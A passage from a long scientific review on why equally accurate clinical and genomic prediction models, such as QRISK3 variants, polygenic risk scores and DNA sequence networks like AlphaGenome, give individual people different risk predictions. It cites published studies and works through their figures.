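| Plus new variables from QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% |
| Plus alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart muscle and heavy use of health care | 7.7–16.1% |
| Plus calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| Plus region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| Same model, with a better method of filling in missing values | 4.4–16.3% |

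The C-statistic for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 over the whole series.

The calendar year had the largest effect. Rates of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year during the study, so a model that includes the year predicts lower risks for recent patients. Pate and colleagues estimated that the first model would have put 6.7 million people in England above the 10% threshold in 2016, and that switching to the last model would have moved 3.8 million of them below it.

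For patients assessed in the same year, including the year in the model lowers everyone's predicted risk by a similar proportion. This hardly changes their ranking, so the C-statistic cannot show which model's risks are right, but a calibration check on recent patients could. The researchers had not established whether changes in how practices use the database explain part of the decline, although they also found a decline among people already taking statins.

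General practices differ in ways that the QRISK variables do not capture. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models … reliably predict individual risks?*, studied 3.6 million patients at 392 practices. Across practices, the rate of new heart disease and stroke ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 cases per 100 patients a year. The researchers kept the QRISK3 formula but added a term for each practice that raises or lowers the predicted risk of all its patients. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% then had predicted risks from 7.2% to 13.7%. Among those with a QRISK3 risk between 10.5% and 11.5%, 24.4% dropped to 10% or lower.

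The C-statistic was 0.850 without the practice terms and 0.852 with them. Chance could not explain the variation between practices. When Li and colleagues simulated data in which all practices were alike, the practice terms had a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with about 0.17 in the real data.

Like marker Z in the invented example, the practice stands in for information that the original model lacks. It may reflect poorer health that nobody recorded among patients at some practices, or staff who record more, and it is hard to tell which. The share of patients with no body mass index on file ranged from about 19% at the more thorough practices to 60% at the least thorough. If the difference lies in record-keeping, the practice term corrects for how staff enter data and carries little information about the patient's heart.

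Riley and Collins point out that when predictors are strongly correlated, redeveloped models may select different ones and still give each person a similar risk. The evening blood test and rising creatinine were an extreme example of this.

### Model type and the coding of the outcome

In a 2020 study, Li and colleagues compared 19 models that used almost the same variables but different techniques, on 3.66 million patients from 391 practices. Twelve were families of machine learning models, including random forests and neural networks, and the other seven were statistical models, including QRISK3. All had C-statistics of about 0.87.

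The models still gave the same patients very different risks. Patients with a QRISK3 risk between 9.5% and 10.5% had risks between 2.9% and 9.2% with a random forest and between 2.4% and 7.2% with a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients whose QRISK3 risk was above 7.5%, 57.8% would have fallen below that level with another model.

Much of this gap comes from how the models handle censored records, which end before the ten years are up because the patient moved to another practice or died. Nobody knows whether these patients would have developed heart disease within that time. QRISK3 and the other survival models count them only for as long as they were observed. The common machine learning methods require a yes or no for each patient, and in this study they counted censored patients as free of disease. This affected most of the data, since excluding censored records left only 0.45 million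 of the 3.66 million patients.

The machine learning models therefore predicted risks that were too low. This was clear when Li and colleagues plotted predicted against observed risks, but not from the C-statistic or the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes). The models ranked patients equally well but were not equally well calibrated, so the figure of 57.8% overstates how far equally accurate models disagree.

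Some disagreement remains after allowing for this. Patients within one point of each other under QRISK3 spread across almost five points under the neural network. They would have stayed close together if the network had underestimated everyone's risk in the same way. Li and colleagues also found that the same type of model gave different individual predictions when they built it with different software packages, which offer different settings.

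Choosing how to treat censored patients is in effect part of coding the outcome, because it determines who counts as free of disease. None of these cardiovascular studies varied the other part, the list of diagnoses that count as heart disease or stroke. Barreñada and colleagues note that hospitals define some outcomes differently, including delirium and bloodstream infections from catheters, so models of those outcomes could also disagree because they predict slightly different things.

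### Tuning and random seeds

Developers make some choices that have no obvious clinical meaning. Most machine learning methods have settings called hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, that developers must fix before training. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a chosen measure. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only that measure changes.

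One study used Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer. For each task, the researchers tuned four types of tree-based model with 15 different scores, including AUROC and the Brier score, producing 180 models in total. Tuning for AUROC often did not produce the model with the best AUROC on the test patients.

Models of the same type often had similar overall performance but gave individual patients very different risks. Among one set of gradient boosting models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 51%. But when the researchers classified patients by applying a threshold to the predicted risks, most models agreed with the AUROC-tuned model on more than 70% of patients. One decision tree model for lung cancer classified every patient the same way as the AUROC-tuned model, although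 its predicted risks were different.

Agreement of 70% is weaker than it sounds. Vereijken and colleagues point out that in the lung cancer task, two models with that level of agreement would classify about 13,000 of the 43,342 test patients differently. When an outcome is rare, any model will place most patients below the threshold, and this alone produces a lot of agreement. Two models that each flagged 15% of patients independently at random would agree on about 75% of all patients.

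The researchers chose the patient whose risk ranged from 1.5% to 51% as an example, and they do not report how common such cases are. Some of the models were also clearly not equivalent. With AdaBoost, another method that combines trees, most tuning scores produced models with discrimination at least 10% below that of the best three.

The random seed is the most arbitrary source of disagreement, because developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, trained groups of recurrent networks on hospital records. Predictions for individual patients and the best decisions for them varied significantly, but AUROC and calibration error did not reflect this variation. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using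 deep learning*, repeatedly trained the same model on the same data for outpatient prediction tasks. Overall performance remained stable, but results for individual patients changed significantly. Miller and Blume add that retraining can reorder the highest-risk patients, which matters when a hospital has only enough staff or beds for those at the top of the list.

The effect of the seed varies greatly between tasks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* measured it in medical images, using 50 copies of each network that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images for which the copies did not all give the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for one network that classified blood cells to 50% for one used on breast ultrasound scans. This measure is strict because an image counts even if only one of the 50 copies gives a different prediction.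 The ultrasound data were also scarce. In one set of ultrasound networks, accuracy differed by up to 16% between copies, but the test could not establish that any copy was truly better than another.

The blood cell networks were about 99% accurate, so they could not disagree often. If two yes-or-no classifiers each misclassify 1% of patients, they can disagree on at most 2%, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Models that predict future illness usually make many more errors, so equally accurate models can disagree on many more patients.

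### How much each source contributes

Barreñada and colleagues compared several of these sources in one experiment. They estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, using six predictors such as age and tumour size. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of measuring the predictors or filling in missing values, and three choices of training data, from hospitals in Leuven, Rome or Malmö, which gave 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven.

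The table compares these with 100 models that all used the researchers' preferred method and differed only in their training sample. The spread is the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. The figures are averages over the 100 patients, and the decision threshold is a risk of 10%.

| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spread when only the sample differs | 22 points | 4 points |
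| Spread when everything differs | 46 points | 39 points |
| Models that contradict the majority when only the sample differs | 6% | 1% |
| Models that contradict the majority when everything differs | 12% | 11% |

The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every case. More data almost eliminated the disagreement due to sampling but had little effect on the rest. Bootstrapping one dataset with one method would have missed most of the disagreement, because it changes only the sample.

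The 39-point figure overstates how much equally accurate models disagree. The average AUROC was stable, but individual models trained on 10,000 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some were worse than using no model, and careful validation would have rejected those. Some of the spread reflects real differences between the three hospitals. The larger training samples were synthetic, generated to resemble the original patients.

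On the other hand, every model used the same six predictors. In the primary care records, adding variables changed many patients' risks by several points, so an experiment that also varied the predictors could have found more disagreement.

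## Do equally accurate polygenic scores agree, in new populations and about one person?

A polygenic risk score (PRS) is a simple sum computed from a person's DNA. Because DNA stays the same from conception, the score does not depend on the habits of hospital staff, as a model built on hospital records does. Developers can still build many scores that predict a disease equally well in the population they studied. Some of these scores work better than others in new populations, and they can disagree about individuals even in the original population.

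### How developers build a score

People's DNA is mostly identical, and a score uses some of the places where it differs. Most of these are single-letter differences, called single nucleotide polymorphisms. Since people have two copies of each chromosome, a person carries zero, one or two copies of the version that the score counts. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, give the usual formula for person j:

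PRS_j = Σ β_i × dosage_ij

Here dosage_ij is the number of copies of variant i that person j carries, β_i is that variant's weight, and the sum runs over all variants in the score. If a score has three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.25.

The weights come from a genome-wide association study, which tests a very large number of variants, one at a time, for an association with a disease or trait. A variant can be associated with a disease without affecting it, because variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together and a neighbour may be a cause. Geneticists call the resulting correlation between variants linkage disequilibrium (LD) and often measure it by r², the squared correlation between the numbers of copies people carry of two variants.

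A developer who added up every associated variant would count the same signal many times. A common remedy is clumping, in which software groups the variant with the strongest association with nearby variants that are correlated with it, then repeats this with the remaining variants. The developer keeps one variant from each group, usually the one with the strongest association, known as the index variant. By chance, a neighbour of the causal variant can easily show a stronger association than the causal variant itself.

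Such a mistake barely reduces a score's accuracy in the population where it was developed. In a hypothetical example, variant C affects a trait and explains 1% of its variance. A neighbouring variant, T, has no effect but is correlated with C at 0.98 in that population. A score that uses T instead of C then explains 0.98² × 1%, or about 0.96%, of the variance, and a test on held-out people from the same population would probably not detect the difference.

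Populations have different histories of migration and mixing, so C and T may have a correlation of only 0.4 in another population. If C is equally common there and has the same effect, it still explains 1% of the variance, whereas T can explain at most 0.16%. The developer also carries over T's old weight, which is now far too large, so including T gives a higher squared prediction error than leaving T out, by about 0.18% of the trait's variance. C and T are like rising creatinine and the evening blood test, which were interchangeable only at the hospital that supplied the training data.

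### A thousand scores for eye pressure

D'Amour and colleagues tested this with real data on intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors use to assess glaucoma risk. The data came from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 British volunteers. An association study found 4,054 variants linked to eye pressure, on 16 chromosomes. The researchers used PLINK, a standard genetics program, to sort the variants into 129 clusters. A variant could join a cluster if it lay within 250,000 DNA letters of the cluster's index variant and had an r² of at least 0.5 with it.

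They then made 1,000 sets of 129 variants, taking one variant from each cluster. The first set contained the index variants, and they chose the variants in the other 999 at random. For each set they fitted a linear regression that predicted eye pressure from the 129 variants, age, sex and body mass index. Because they refitted the weights each time, every set had weights suited to the training data, and the scores differed only in which variants represented the clusters.

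The researchers classified participants as British if they were close enough, on the ten main axes of genetic variation, to the centre of the group who described themselves as British. They trained the models on 82,309 of these people and tested them on another 9,662. They also tested the models on the remaining 14,898 participants, whom they labelled "non-British".

In the British test group, all 1,000 models had similar errors, and the index variants did slightly better than most random choices. In the non-British group, the errors were larger and varied far more from model to model, and the index variants lost their advantage. The genetic information still generally improved on a model with only age, sex and body mass index, but by a smaller and much less predictable amount. The rank correlation between a model's performance in the two groups was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to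 0.20), so a developer who chose the best model on British data would have learned almost nothing about which one worked best in the non-British group.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than the wider spread. When models hardly differ in one group, their order there is mostly chance and will not match their order in another group. The wider spread is harder to explain by chance because it appeared in the non-British group, which was the larger of the two, so sampling error should have made its results less scattered.

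The clusters were also looser than the example of C and T. Two variants that each have an r² of 0.5 with the index variant can, in principle, be uncorrelated with each other. The experiment chose variants at random, which no developer would do. It therefore shows how much can depend on a choice that barely affects validation in the population used for training, but published scores could differ from each other by less or more. The single "non-British" group mixes people of many ancestries, so we can't tell for which ancestries the models failed.

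### When every score transfers badly

The rise in the average error is separate from the spread and may have structural causes. A variant can be common in one population and rare in another, or have a different effect where other genes or living conditions differ. The environment may also matter more for the trait in one population than in another. These differences can reduce the accuracy of every score that the training data could support.

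Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimated that differences in LD and variant frequency can explain 70–80% of the accuracy lost when scores from European data are applied to people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. The LD part of the loss could be due to underspecification if the original study measured the causal variant, because a score could then include that variant without losing accuracy. If the study did not measure it, the cause is structural mismatch, since every score has to use a neighbouring variant instead.

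Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, dropped the division into populations and calculated a separate accuracy for each person. They asked how closely the score should match the person's true genetic value, meaning the sum that would result if every weight were known exactly. In simplified form,

accuracy for person i = 1 − U_i / V,

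where V is the variance of genetic values and U_i is the uncertainty that remains about this person's value after training. U_i is large for people with combinations of variants that are rare in the training data, the counterpart of a patient with rising creatinine and no evening blood test.

The researchers trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people whom UK Biobank labels white British and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They measured each patient's genetic distance from the centre of the training group. Averaged over the traits, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. The height score had the same average accuracy, 0.71, for the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients as for the most distant tenth of European Americans.

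The correlation of −0.95 arises partly because the formula for accuracy depends on distance. Measured height provides a more independent check. When Ding and colleagues grouped patients by distance, the match between score and measured height also weakened steadily as distance increased, with a correlation of −0.92.

Their calculation assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone and leaves out the environment, so the decline cannot come from differences in either. In simulations with real genotypes and identical effects, accuracy in the closest tenth of people was about four times that in the most distant tenth. Ding and colleagues did not compare rival scores, and part of U_i is sampling error that a larger study would reduce. But U_i also measures how much predictions for a person vary among the sets of weights that fit the training data. It grows with distance, much as the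 spread among the thousand eye-pressure models grew outside the British group.

The same work gives a clear example of structural mismatch. A variant called Duffy-null is strongly associated with the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is so rare in white British people that it was missing from the training data. In Los Angeles, patients who were genetically further from the training group tended to have slightly lower neutrophil counts (a correlation of −0.04) but higher scores (0.08). Ding and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the missing variant. Any other score built from the same training data would also have lacked it.

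*Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) compared scores built from European studies with scores built from more diverse ones. The diverse studies improved accuracy most for haemoglobin and white blood cell count, two traits strongly affected by some variants that are more common in certain ancestries. Accuracy also differed as much between ancestries from different regions of Africa as between continental ancestries outside Africa, so a developer who tests a score in one African population cannot assume that the result holds in another.

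Smaller genetic differences may matter too. Debernardi, Savoca and colleagues (2024), in *Population Heterogeneity and Selection of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Scores*, tested coronary scores in two Italian studies whose participants all counted as European. They looked closely at five scores that other groups had developed and evaluated entirely in Europeans. In the larger study, with 3,359 people, the distributions of four of the five scores varied noticeably between parts of Italy. Northern Italians had lower values on three scores, and Sardinians had higher values on three. A single national cut-off would then flag different shares of people in each region, even if the score ranked patients equally well everywhere.

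Part of this pattern may come from the study's design. Fewer of the northern participants were heart attack patients, and patients have higher scores on average, so the north would have had a lower average score even if its population were genetically identical to the rest. The study also included only 68 Sardinians. The scores ranked differently in the two Italian studies. One score did better in the smaller study and another did much better in the larger one, but the smaller study had only 576 people and its estimates were imprecise.

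### Two scores for the same disease

Polygenic scores can disagree about individuals even without being applied to a new population. Clifton and colleagues compared pairs of published scores for three conditions in white British participants in UK Biobank. The two breast cancer scores drew largely on the same association data, but one uses 313 variants and the other 118,388, and their developers used different statistical methods to choose the variants and weights. The researchers tested both scores in 171,490 women, of whom 6,347 later developed breast cancer.

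| | Breast cancer | High blood pressure | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of each score, with age and sex | 0.638 and 0.641 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| AUROC of each score, without age and sex | 0.63 and 0.64 | 0.57 and 0.59 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Share of the first score's top 1% who are in the second's top 1% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
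| Share of the first score's top 5% who are in the second's top 5% | 35.7% | 35.8% | 40.0% |

The top 1% matters because some advocates compare that group's risk to the risk from a harmful single-gene mutation, which can lead to intensive screening or treatment. More than three-quarters of the women in the top 1% on one breast cancer score were outside the top 1% on the other.

Of the 1,715 women in the first score's top 1%, about 86% were also in the second score's top fifth, and only 3% fell below its 60th percentile. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.65, they should share about 22% of their top 1% and 35% of their top 5%, which is very close to what Clifton and colleagues found. The small overlap is therefore a result of the moderate correlation and the very selective cut-off, not of unusual instability at the extremes.

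Two scores can have the same AUROC but correlate only moderately because each is a weak predictor. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) analysed published results for 926 scores and 310 diseases. At a cut-off that flags 5% of the people who stay healthy, the median score detects 11% of those who become ill. Women who develop breast cancer have an average score for the disease only 0.37 standard deviations higher than women who do not. Two scores can each detect about a tenth of future cases while identifying largely different people.

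Agreement also depends heavily on which scores one compares. Muslimova, Dias Pereira and colleagues (2023) varied the construction method and the source data for cardiovascular scores and found rank correlations from 0.17 to 0.93.

### Forty-eight scores for coronary disease

The largest comparison so far covers coronary heart disease. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for 171,095 participants in All of Us, a US research programme with volunteers of many ancestries. They put each score into a model with age and sex and treated scores as practically equivalent if their AUROCs and Brier scores were within 0.02 of the best. Forty-six scores met this standard, yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. The intraclass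 correlation was 0.373, where 1 means all scores give each person the same result and 0 means they agree no better than chance. In two other US biobanks, with 41,193 and 53,092 participants, the sets of equivalent scores were different but agreement was similarly poor.

The study's preprint reported 48 equivalent scores and an intraclass correlation of 0.351. It also reported that about 84% of participants were in the top fifth of risk on at least one score and in the bottom fifth on at least one other.

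This figure depends strongly on the number of scores, because each extra score gives a person another chance to land in an extreme group. Suppose every score is the sum of a shared genetic signal and its own random error, and any two scores have about the correlation the preprint found. With 48 such scores, a little over 80% of people would be in the top fifth on at least one score and the bottom fifth on at least one other. The 84% therefore adds very little information beyond the correlation of 0.351. On the same assumptions, about 16% of people would be in the top 5% on at least one of the 46 scores and the bottom 5% on another, compared with the published 20%.

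The standard for equivalence is also lenient. In this population, a margin of 0.02 on the Brier score is too wide to exclude even a model that gives everyone the same risk. About 10.3% of participants had coronary disease, so assigning everyone that risk would give a Brier score of 0.092. The best model in the preprint scored 0.0825, a difference of only about half the margin.

AUROC is a better test, but age and sex account for much of a model's AUROC. Participants with coronary disease were on average 14 years older than those without, so any model that includes age will rank people fairly well. The best model had an AUROC of 0.777. In the preprint, the odds of disease rose by a factor of 1.46 for each standard deviation of the strongest score and by only 1.10 for the weakest. If the scores follow bell curves, their AUROCs alone would be roughly 0.61 and 0.53. The weakest is barely better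 than guessing, and few geneticists would call the two equivalent tests of inherited risk. The AUROC of the dementia scores in the study by Clifton and colleagues similarly falls from 0.80 to below 0.6 without age and sex.

Stricter standards leave fewer scores, and those that remain agree better. The preprint gives these results for All of Us:

| Standard for equivalence | Scores that meet it | Intraclass correlation |
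|---|---|---|
| Within 0.02 of the best | 48 | 0.351 |
| Within 0.01 | 19 | 0.555 |
| Within 0.005 | 5 | 0.734 |
| No statistically clear difference from the best | 2 | 0.649 |

With five scores and a correlation of 0.734, the same calculation gives only about 1% of people who would be in the top fifth on one score and the bottom fifth on another, compared with a little over 80% for 48 scores. Most of the large reversals therefore come from including many weak scores.

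Even the best scores disagree somewhat. The five scores include two pairs that were each built by one team from shared data, which raises the agreement within each pair. The two scores in the last row come from different teams, and their correlation of 0.649 is nearly the same as that between the two breast cancer scores. At that correlation, most people in one score's top 1% would still fall outside the other's. The preprint also found that the best score varied with the measure, the biobank and the ancestry group, so a clinic could not resolve the disagreement by always using the best one.

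Michael Levin, who helped lead the study, told Penn Medicine that "the same patient could receive dramatically different risk assessments". The researchers advise clinicians to use the scores alongside clinical and lifestyle factors.

*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment* (2026) tested whether scores disagree more than expected by chance. For a typical person, the estimates varied by 18 percentile points in either direction, about what one would expect if the scores shared a genetic signal and differed by random error. People with conflicting scores had no distinctive medical profile, and nearly all the predictive power was in the part the scores had in common. The disagreement depended on how many variants a score used and how it weighted them, and had little to do with variants that only one score contained.

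This differs from the eye-pressure experiment, which changed only the choice of variant. The two results are compatible. Within one population, correlated variants are good substitutes for each other, so swapping them should have little effect on a person's score. The choice becomes important when the correlation between them changes.

### The uncertainty of a single score

A single score doesn't show a person how much their other possible scores would differ, but a developer can estimate part of this uncertainty. Bayesian methods produce many sets of weights that are plausible given the training data. Calculating the person's score with each set gives a range of values, and the middle 95% of them form a 95% credible interval.

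An earlier analysis, which shares several authors with the ancestry-continuum study, calculated such intervals for 13 traits in 291,273 white British participants in UK Biobank. Among people whose score was in the top tenth, on average only 0.8% had a 95% interval that lay entirely within the top tenth. Nearly everyone whom a clinic would label as high-risk could therefore, given the training data, have a true genetic value below the cut-off.

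This test is demanding because a person can fail it and still be far more likely than not to belong in the top tenth. But the intervals cover only uncertainty about the weights for one method and one set of training data. Like bootstrapping, they don't account for what another team would have done. They can also be too narrow for people unlike the training group. In the simulations by Ding and colleagues, 90% intervals contained the true value 89.7% of the time for the closest tenth of people and 82.4% of the time for the most distant.

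Clinics could use the intervals to avoid false precision. *Impact of individual level uncertainty of lung cancer polygenic risk score* (2024) classifies people as certainly high-risk or certainly low-risk only if their whole interval is beyond the relevant cut-off, and as uncertain if their interval includes it. Under this approach, most people who take a test may get an uncertain result.

### Combined scores and clinical risk

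If scores share a signal and differ by random error, averaging them should cancel much of the error. Suppose that any two single scores have a correlation of ρ and that their errors are unrelated. Two averages, each made from k different scores, then have a correlation of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.35 and k = 10, this is 0.84. Nearly all the predictive power lies in the shared part, which suggests that averaging would lose little useful information.

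*Instability of high polygenic risk classification and mitigation by integrative scoring* tested combined scores on real data. The researchers took published scores for three diseases, including coronary disease, and picked the strongest score from each publication in order of date. These scores were fairly consistently associated with disease in the population as a whole, but they put different people in the high-risk group. According to *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (2025), the people in the top 10% varied widely across 57 coronary scores, and combining several scores reduced this instability significantly. The 2025 study also combined scores, merging two coronary scores developed for several ancestries with scores for cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and other related traits. It found that including the coronary scores improved prediction.

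Some of the gain in stability may come from overlap, because two combined scores that share many component scores will agree whether or not they are right. Averaging also keeps any error that all the components share. For example, if every component comes from European data that lack the Duffy-null variant, the average lacks it too. Combining scores is therefore a reasonable way to reduce random disagreement within a population, but more stable results in that population are not evidence that the combined score will work in another.

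Another remedy is to combine the score with clinical risk factors. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the patient's overall risk, which also depends on age, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol. A large change in percentile can mean a modest change in that risk. From the figures of Hingorani and colleagues, a 50-year-old's ten-year risk is about 3.3% at the 25th percentile of a typical coronary score and about 6.3% at the 75th. But it is 1.8% at the 2.5th percentile and 11% at the 97.5th.

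The estimate that combines a polygenic score with a clinical model is steadier largely because the score has little influence on it. The review *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease* (2026) reports that adding a score to a clinical model usually raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Hingorani and colleagues reanalysed a study that added a polygenic score to QRISK3, the British heart risk calculator, for 186,451 people. The share of future coronary cases above the treatment threshold rose from 81% to 84%. They estimated that doctors would have to genotype 8,879 people to prevent one additional case.

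Even a polygenic score with a small influence on estimated risk can change a decision near a threshold. The 2026 robustness study added its different polygenic scores, one at a time, to SCORE2-OP, a European formula for cardiovascular risk in people aged 70 and over. For 75.6% of participants, at least one model gave a different risk category from the others, and 54.6% were low-risk in one model and high-risk in another. The changes were concentrated near the thresholds in treatment guidelines. As with the 84% in the coronary preprint, a person is counted if even one model differs from the rest, so these percentages will tend to rise with the number of models. They do not give the chance that two particular models would conflict. But they suggest that the choice of score still matters when it is combined with clinical information.

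Companies that sell polygenic scores have a stake in whether the scores agree. MyOme sells a test that combines polygenic and clinical risk. It has also funded research on a coronary score at Levin's institution, and Levin reported that funding as unrelated to the study of 48 scores. Other companies sell scores without disclosing the variants, weights or source data, so outside researchers cannot check whether those scores agree with published ones.

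## Do neural networks that read DNA sequence have the same problem?

A polygenic score has no weight for a variant that the original study did not include. Neural networks that read DNA sequence could fill this gap, because they can predict the effect of any change to that sequence. However, good validation results on their training task are only weak evidence that they predict these effects accurately.

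### What the models learn

Gene expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene, usually as a step towards making a protein. It depends partly on proteins called transcription factors, which attach to short patterns of DNA letters. Some of these patterns are next to the start of the gene, and others are hundreds of thousands of letters away. Over 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). A variant there can still matter if it changes how much a gene is expressed.

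A sequence-to-activity model takes a stretch of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements along it, such as gene expression or how accessible the DNA is to transcription factors. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes about a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements. Developers train these models mainly on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence, and validate them on parts of it left out of training. Avsec and colleagues trained AlphaGenome on three-quarters of the genome and tested it on the rest. It outperformed the best competing model on 22 of 24 such tests.

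To predict what a variant does, a user runs the model twice and subtracts:

predicted effect = f(sequence with the new letter) − f(reference sequence).

A model trained on the reference genome learns from thousands of genes that differ from one another in most of their letters, but never from two versions of the same gene that differ by one letter.

An invented example shows why validation can miss errors in this difference. Suppose that expression, on a logarithmic scale, has a standard deviation of 2 across genes, and that a typical variant changes it by 0.1. Suppose also that a model is perfect except for an error, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that depends on the exact letters. The correlation between predicted and true expression across genes is still 0.995. But the typical error is twice the size of the variant's effect, so if the error changes when the letter does, the model can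 easily predict a decrease where the variant causes an increase. Many models with different errors of this size would validate equally well.

Real validation tests are also easier than they look. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that high scores come largely from telling genes that are on from genes that are off. Differences in level among active genes matter more for disease but contribute less to the scores.

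### The 2023 tests on personal genomes

In 2023, two groups tested whether the models could explain why the same gene is more active in one person than in another. Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, used DNA and expression data from blood-derived cell lines from 421 people. They chose 3,259 genes whose expression was known to vary with nearby variants, inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence, and ran four models on the resulting sequences.

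Within one person, the models ranked the genes fairly well. The average correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.55 for Enformer, 0.52 for ExPecto, 0.51 for Basenji2 and 0.32 for Xpresso. When the same gene was compared across the 421 people, the correlations centred on zero for all four models. Some genes had strongly positive correlations. Others had strongly negative ones, which means the model predicted high expression for the people who had low expression. The sign of a gene's correlation often differed between models, and was less consistent than its strength.

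*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Enformer on brain tissue from 839 people. Across genes, its predictions correlated with average expression at 0.58. When the correlation was calculated across people for each gene separately, it averaged 0.01 over 6,825 genes and ranged from −0.76 to 0.84. It was statistically significant for 598 genes, but had the wrong sign for 195 of these (33%). Among 184 genes where earlier work had identified a probable causal variant, the predictions were in the wrong direction for 80 (43%).

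The expression data did contain a signal that a model could learn. Sasse and colleagues compared Enformer with PrediXcan, a set of simple regressions that predict each gene's expression from the variants near it. Across 1,570 genes, the mean correlation was 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer. PrediXcan had an advantage because its developers had fitted it to differences between people. But like a polygenic score, it can rely on a nearby variant correlated with the causal one, and it cannot handle a variant absent from its training data.

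### Newer models on the same task

Later models have improved on these results. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compared AlphaGenome with Enformer on 300 genes in up to 50 tissues, using data from 953 people. The correlation between predicted and measured expression was negative in 28% of 3,430 gene-tissue combinations for AlphaGenome and 55% for Enformer. For one gene in lung tissue, it rose from −0.81 with Enformer to 0.82 with AlphaGenome. These percentages include negative correlations close to zero, and because the same genes recur in many tissues, the 3,430 combinations provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple models fitted to each gene.

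Like Enformer, AlphaGenome was trained only on reference genomes, so the 2023 failures were not entirely due to the lack of personal genomes in training. But AlphaGenome has a different design, a longer input and more kinds of training data, so its success does not show that Enformer's pipeline could have produced a better model.

Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, used the same cell-line data as Huang and colleagues. AlphaGenome was the best of the models trained only on reference sequence, but its correlations across people were still modest. They then trained small networks on top of several existing models, using the DNA and expression of 50 people. For genes in this training, the best version reached a mean correlation of 0.194 in new people, about as good as gene-by-gene regression.

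No model was reliable for 287 genes on two chromosomes left out of training. Increasing the number of people from 50 to 250 left the correlation for these genes close to zero. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* reports the same pattern in blood samples from 670 people, where further training on personal genomes improved predictions for new people but not for new genes. A network can improve in this way by learning which variants accompany high expression at each gene, as regression does, without learning rules that apply to other genes. There is some evidence of wider learning, however. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that training on matched personal genomes improved predictions for variants, and that the benefit remained after they adapted the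 models to new cell types.

Part of the difficulty may be missing information. When Li, Luo and Huang added measurements of each person's DNA accessibility to a network's input, the mean correlation for new genes rose from about zero to 0.129. Adding up the measurements near the gene, without a network, gave 0.140. Accessibility depends on the cell's state as well as its DNA, so a model that reads only DNA may be unable to recover all of this information, however well its developers train it.

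Models do better in tests of single variants than in tests of whole personal genomes. Avsec and colleagues measured how well models separate increases from decreases in expression, using variants that probably cause a change. AlphaGenome had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best. If users accept only predictions strong enough to have the right direction 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of these variants and Borzoi 19%. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report that AlphaGenome's successor, released in November 2026, finds twice as many causal variants in data from individual cell types as earlier models do, at 90% precision. A personal genome is harder because it contains many variants near each gene, and the model must get their combined effect right.

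### Five copies of one model

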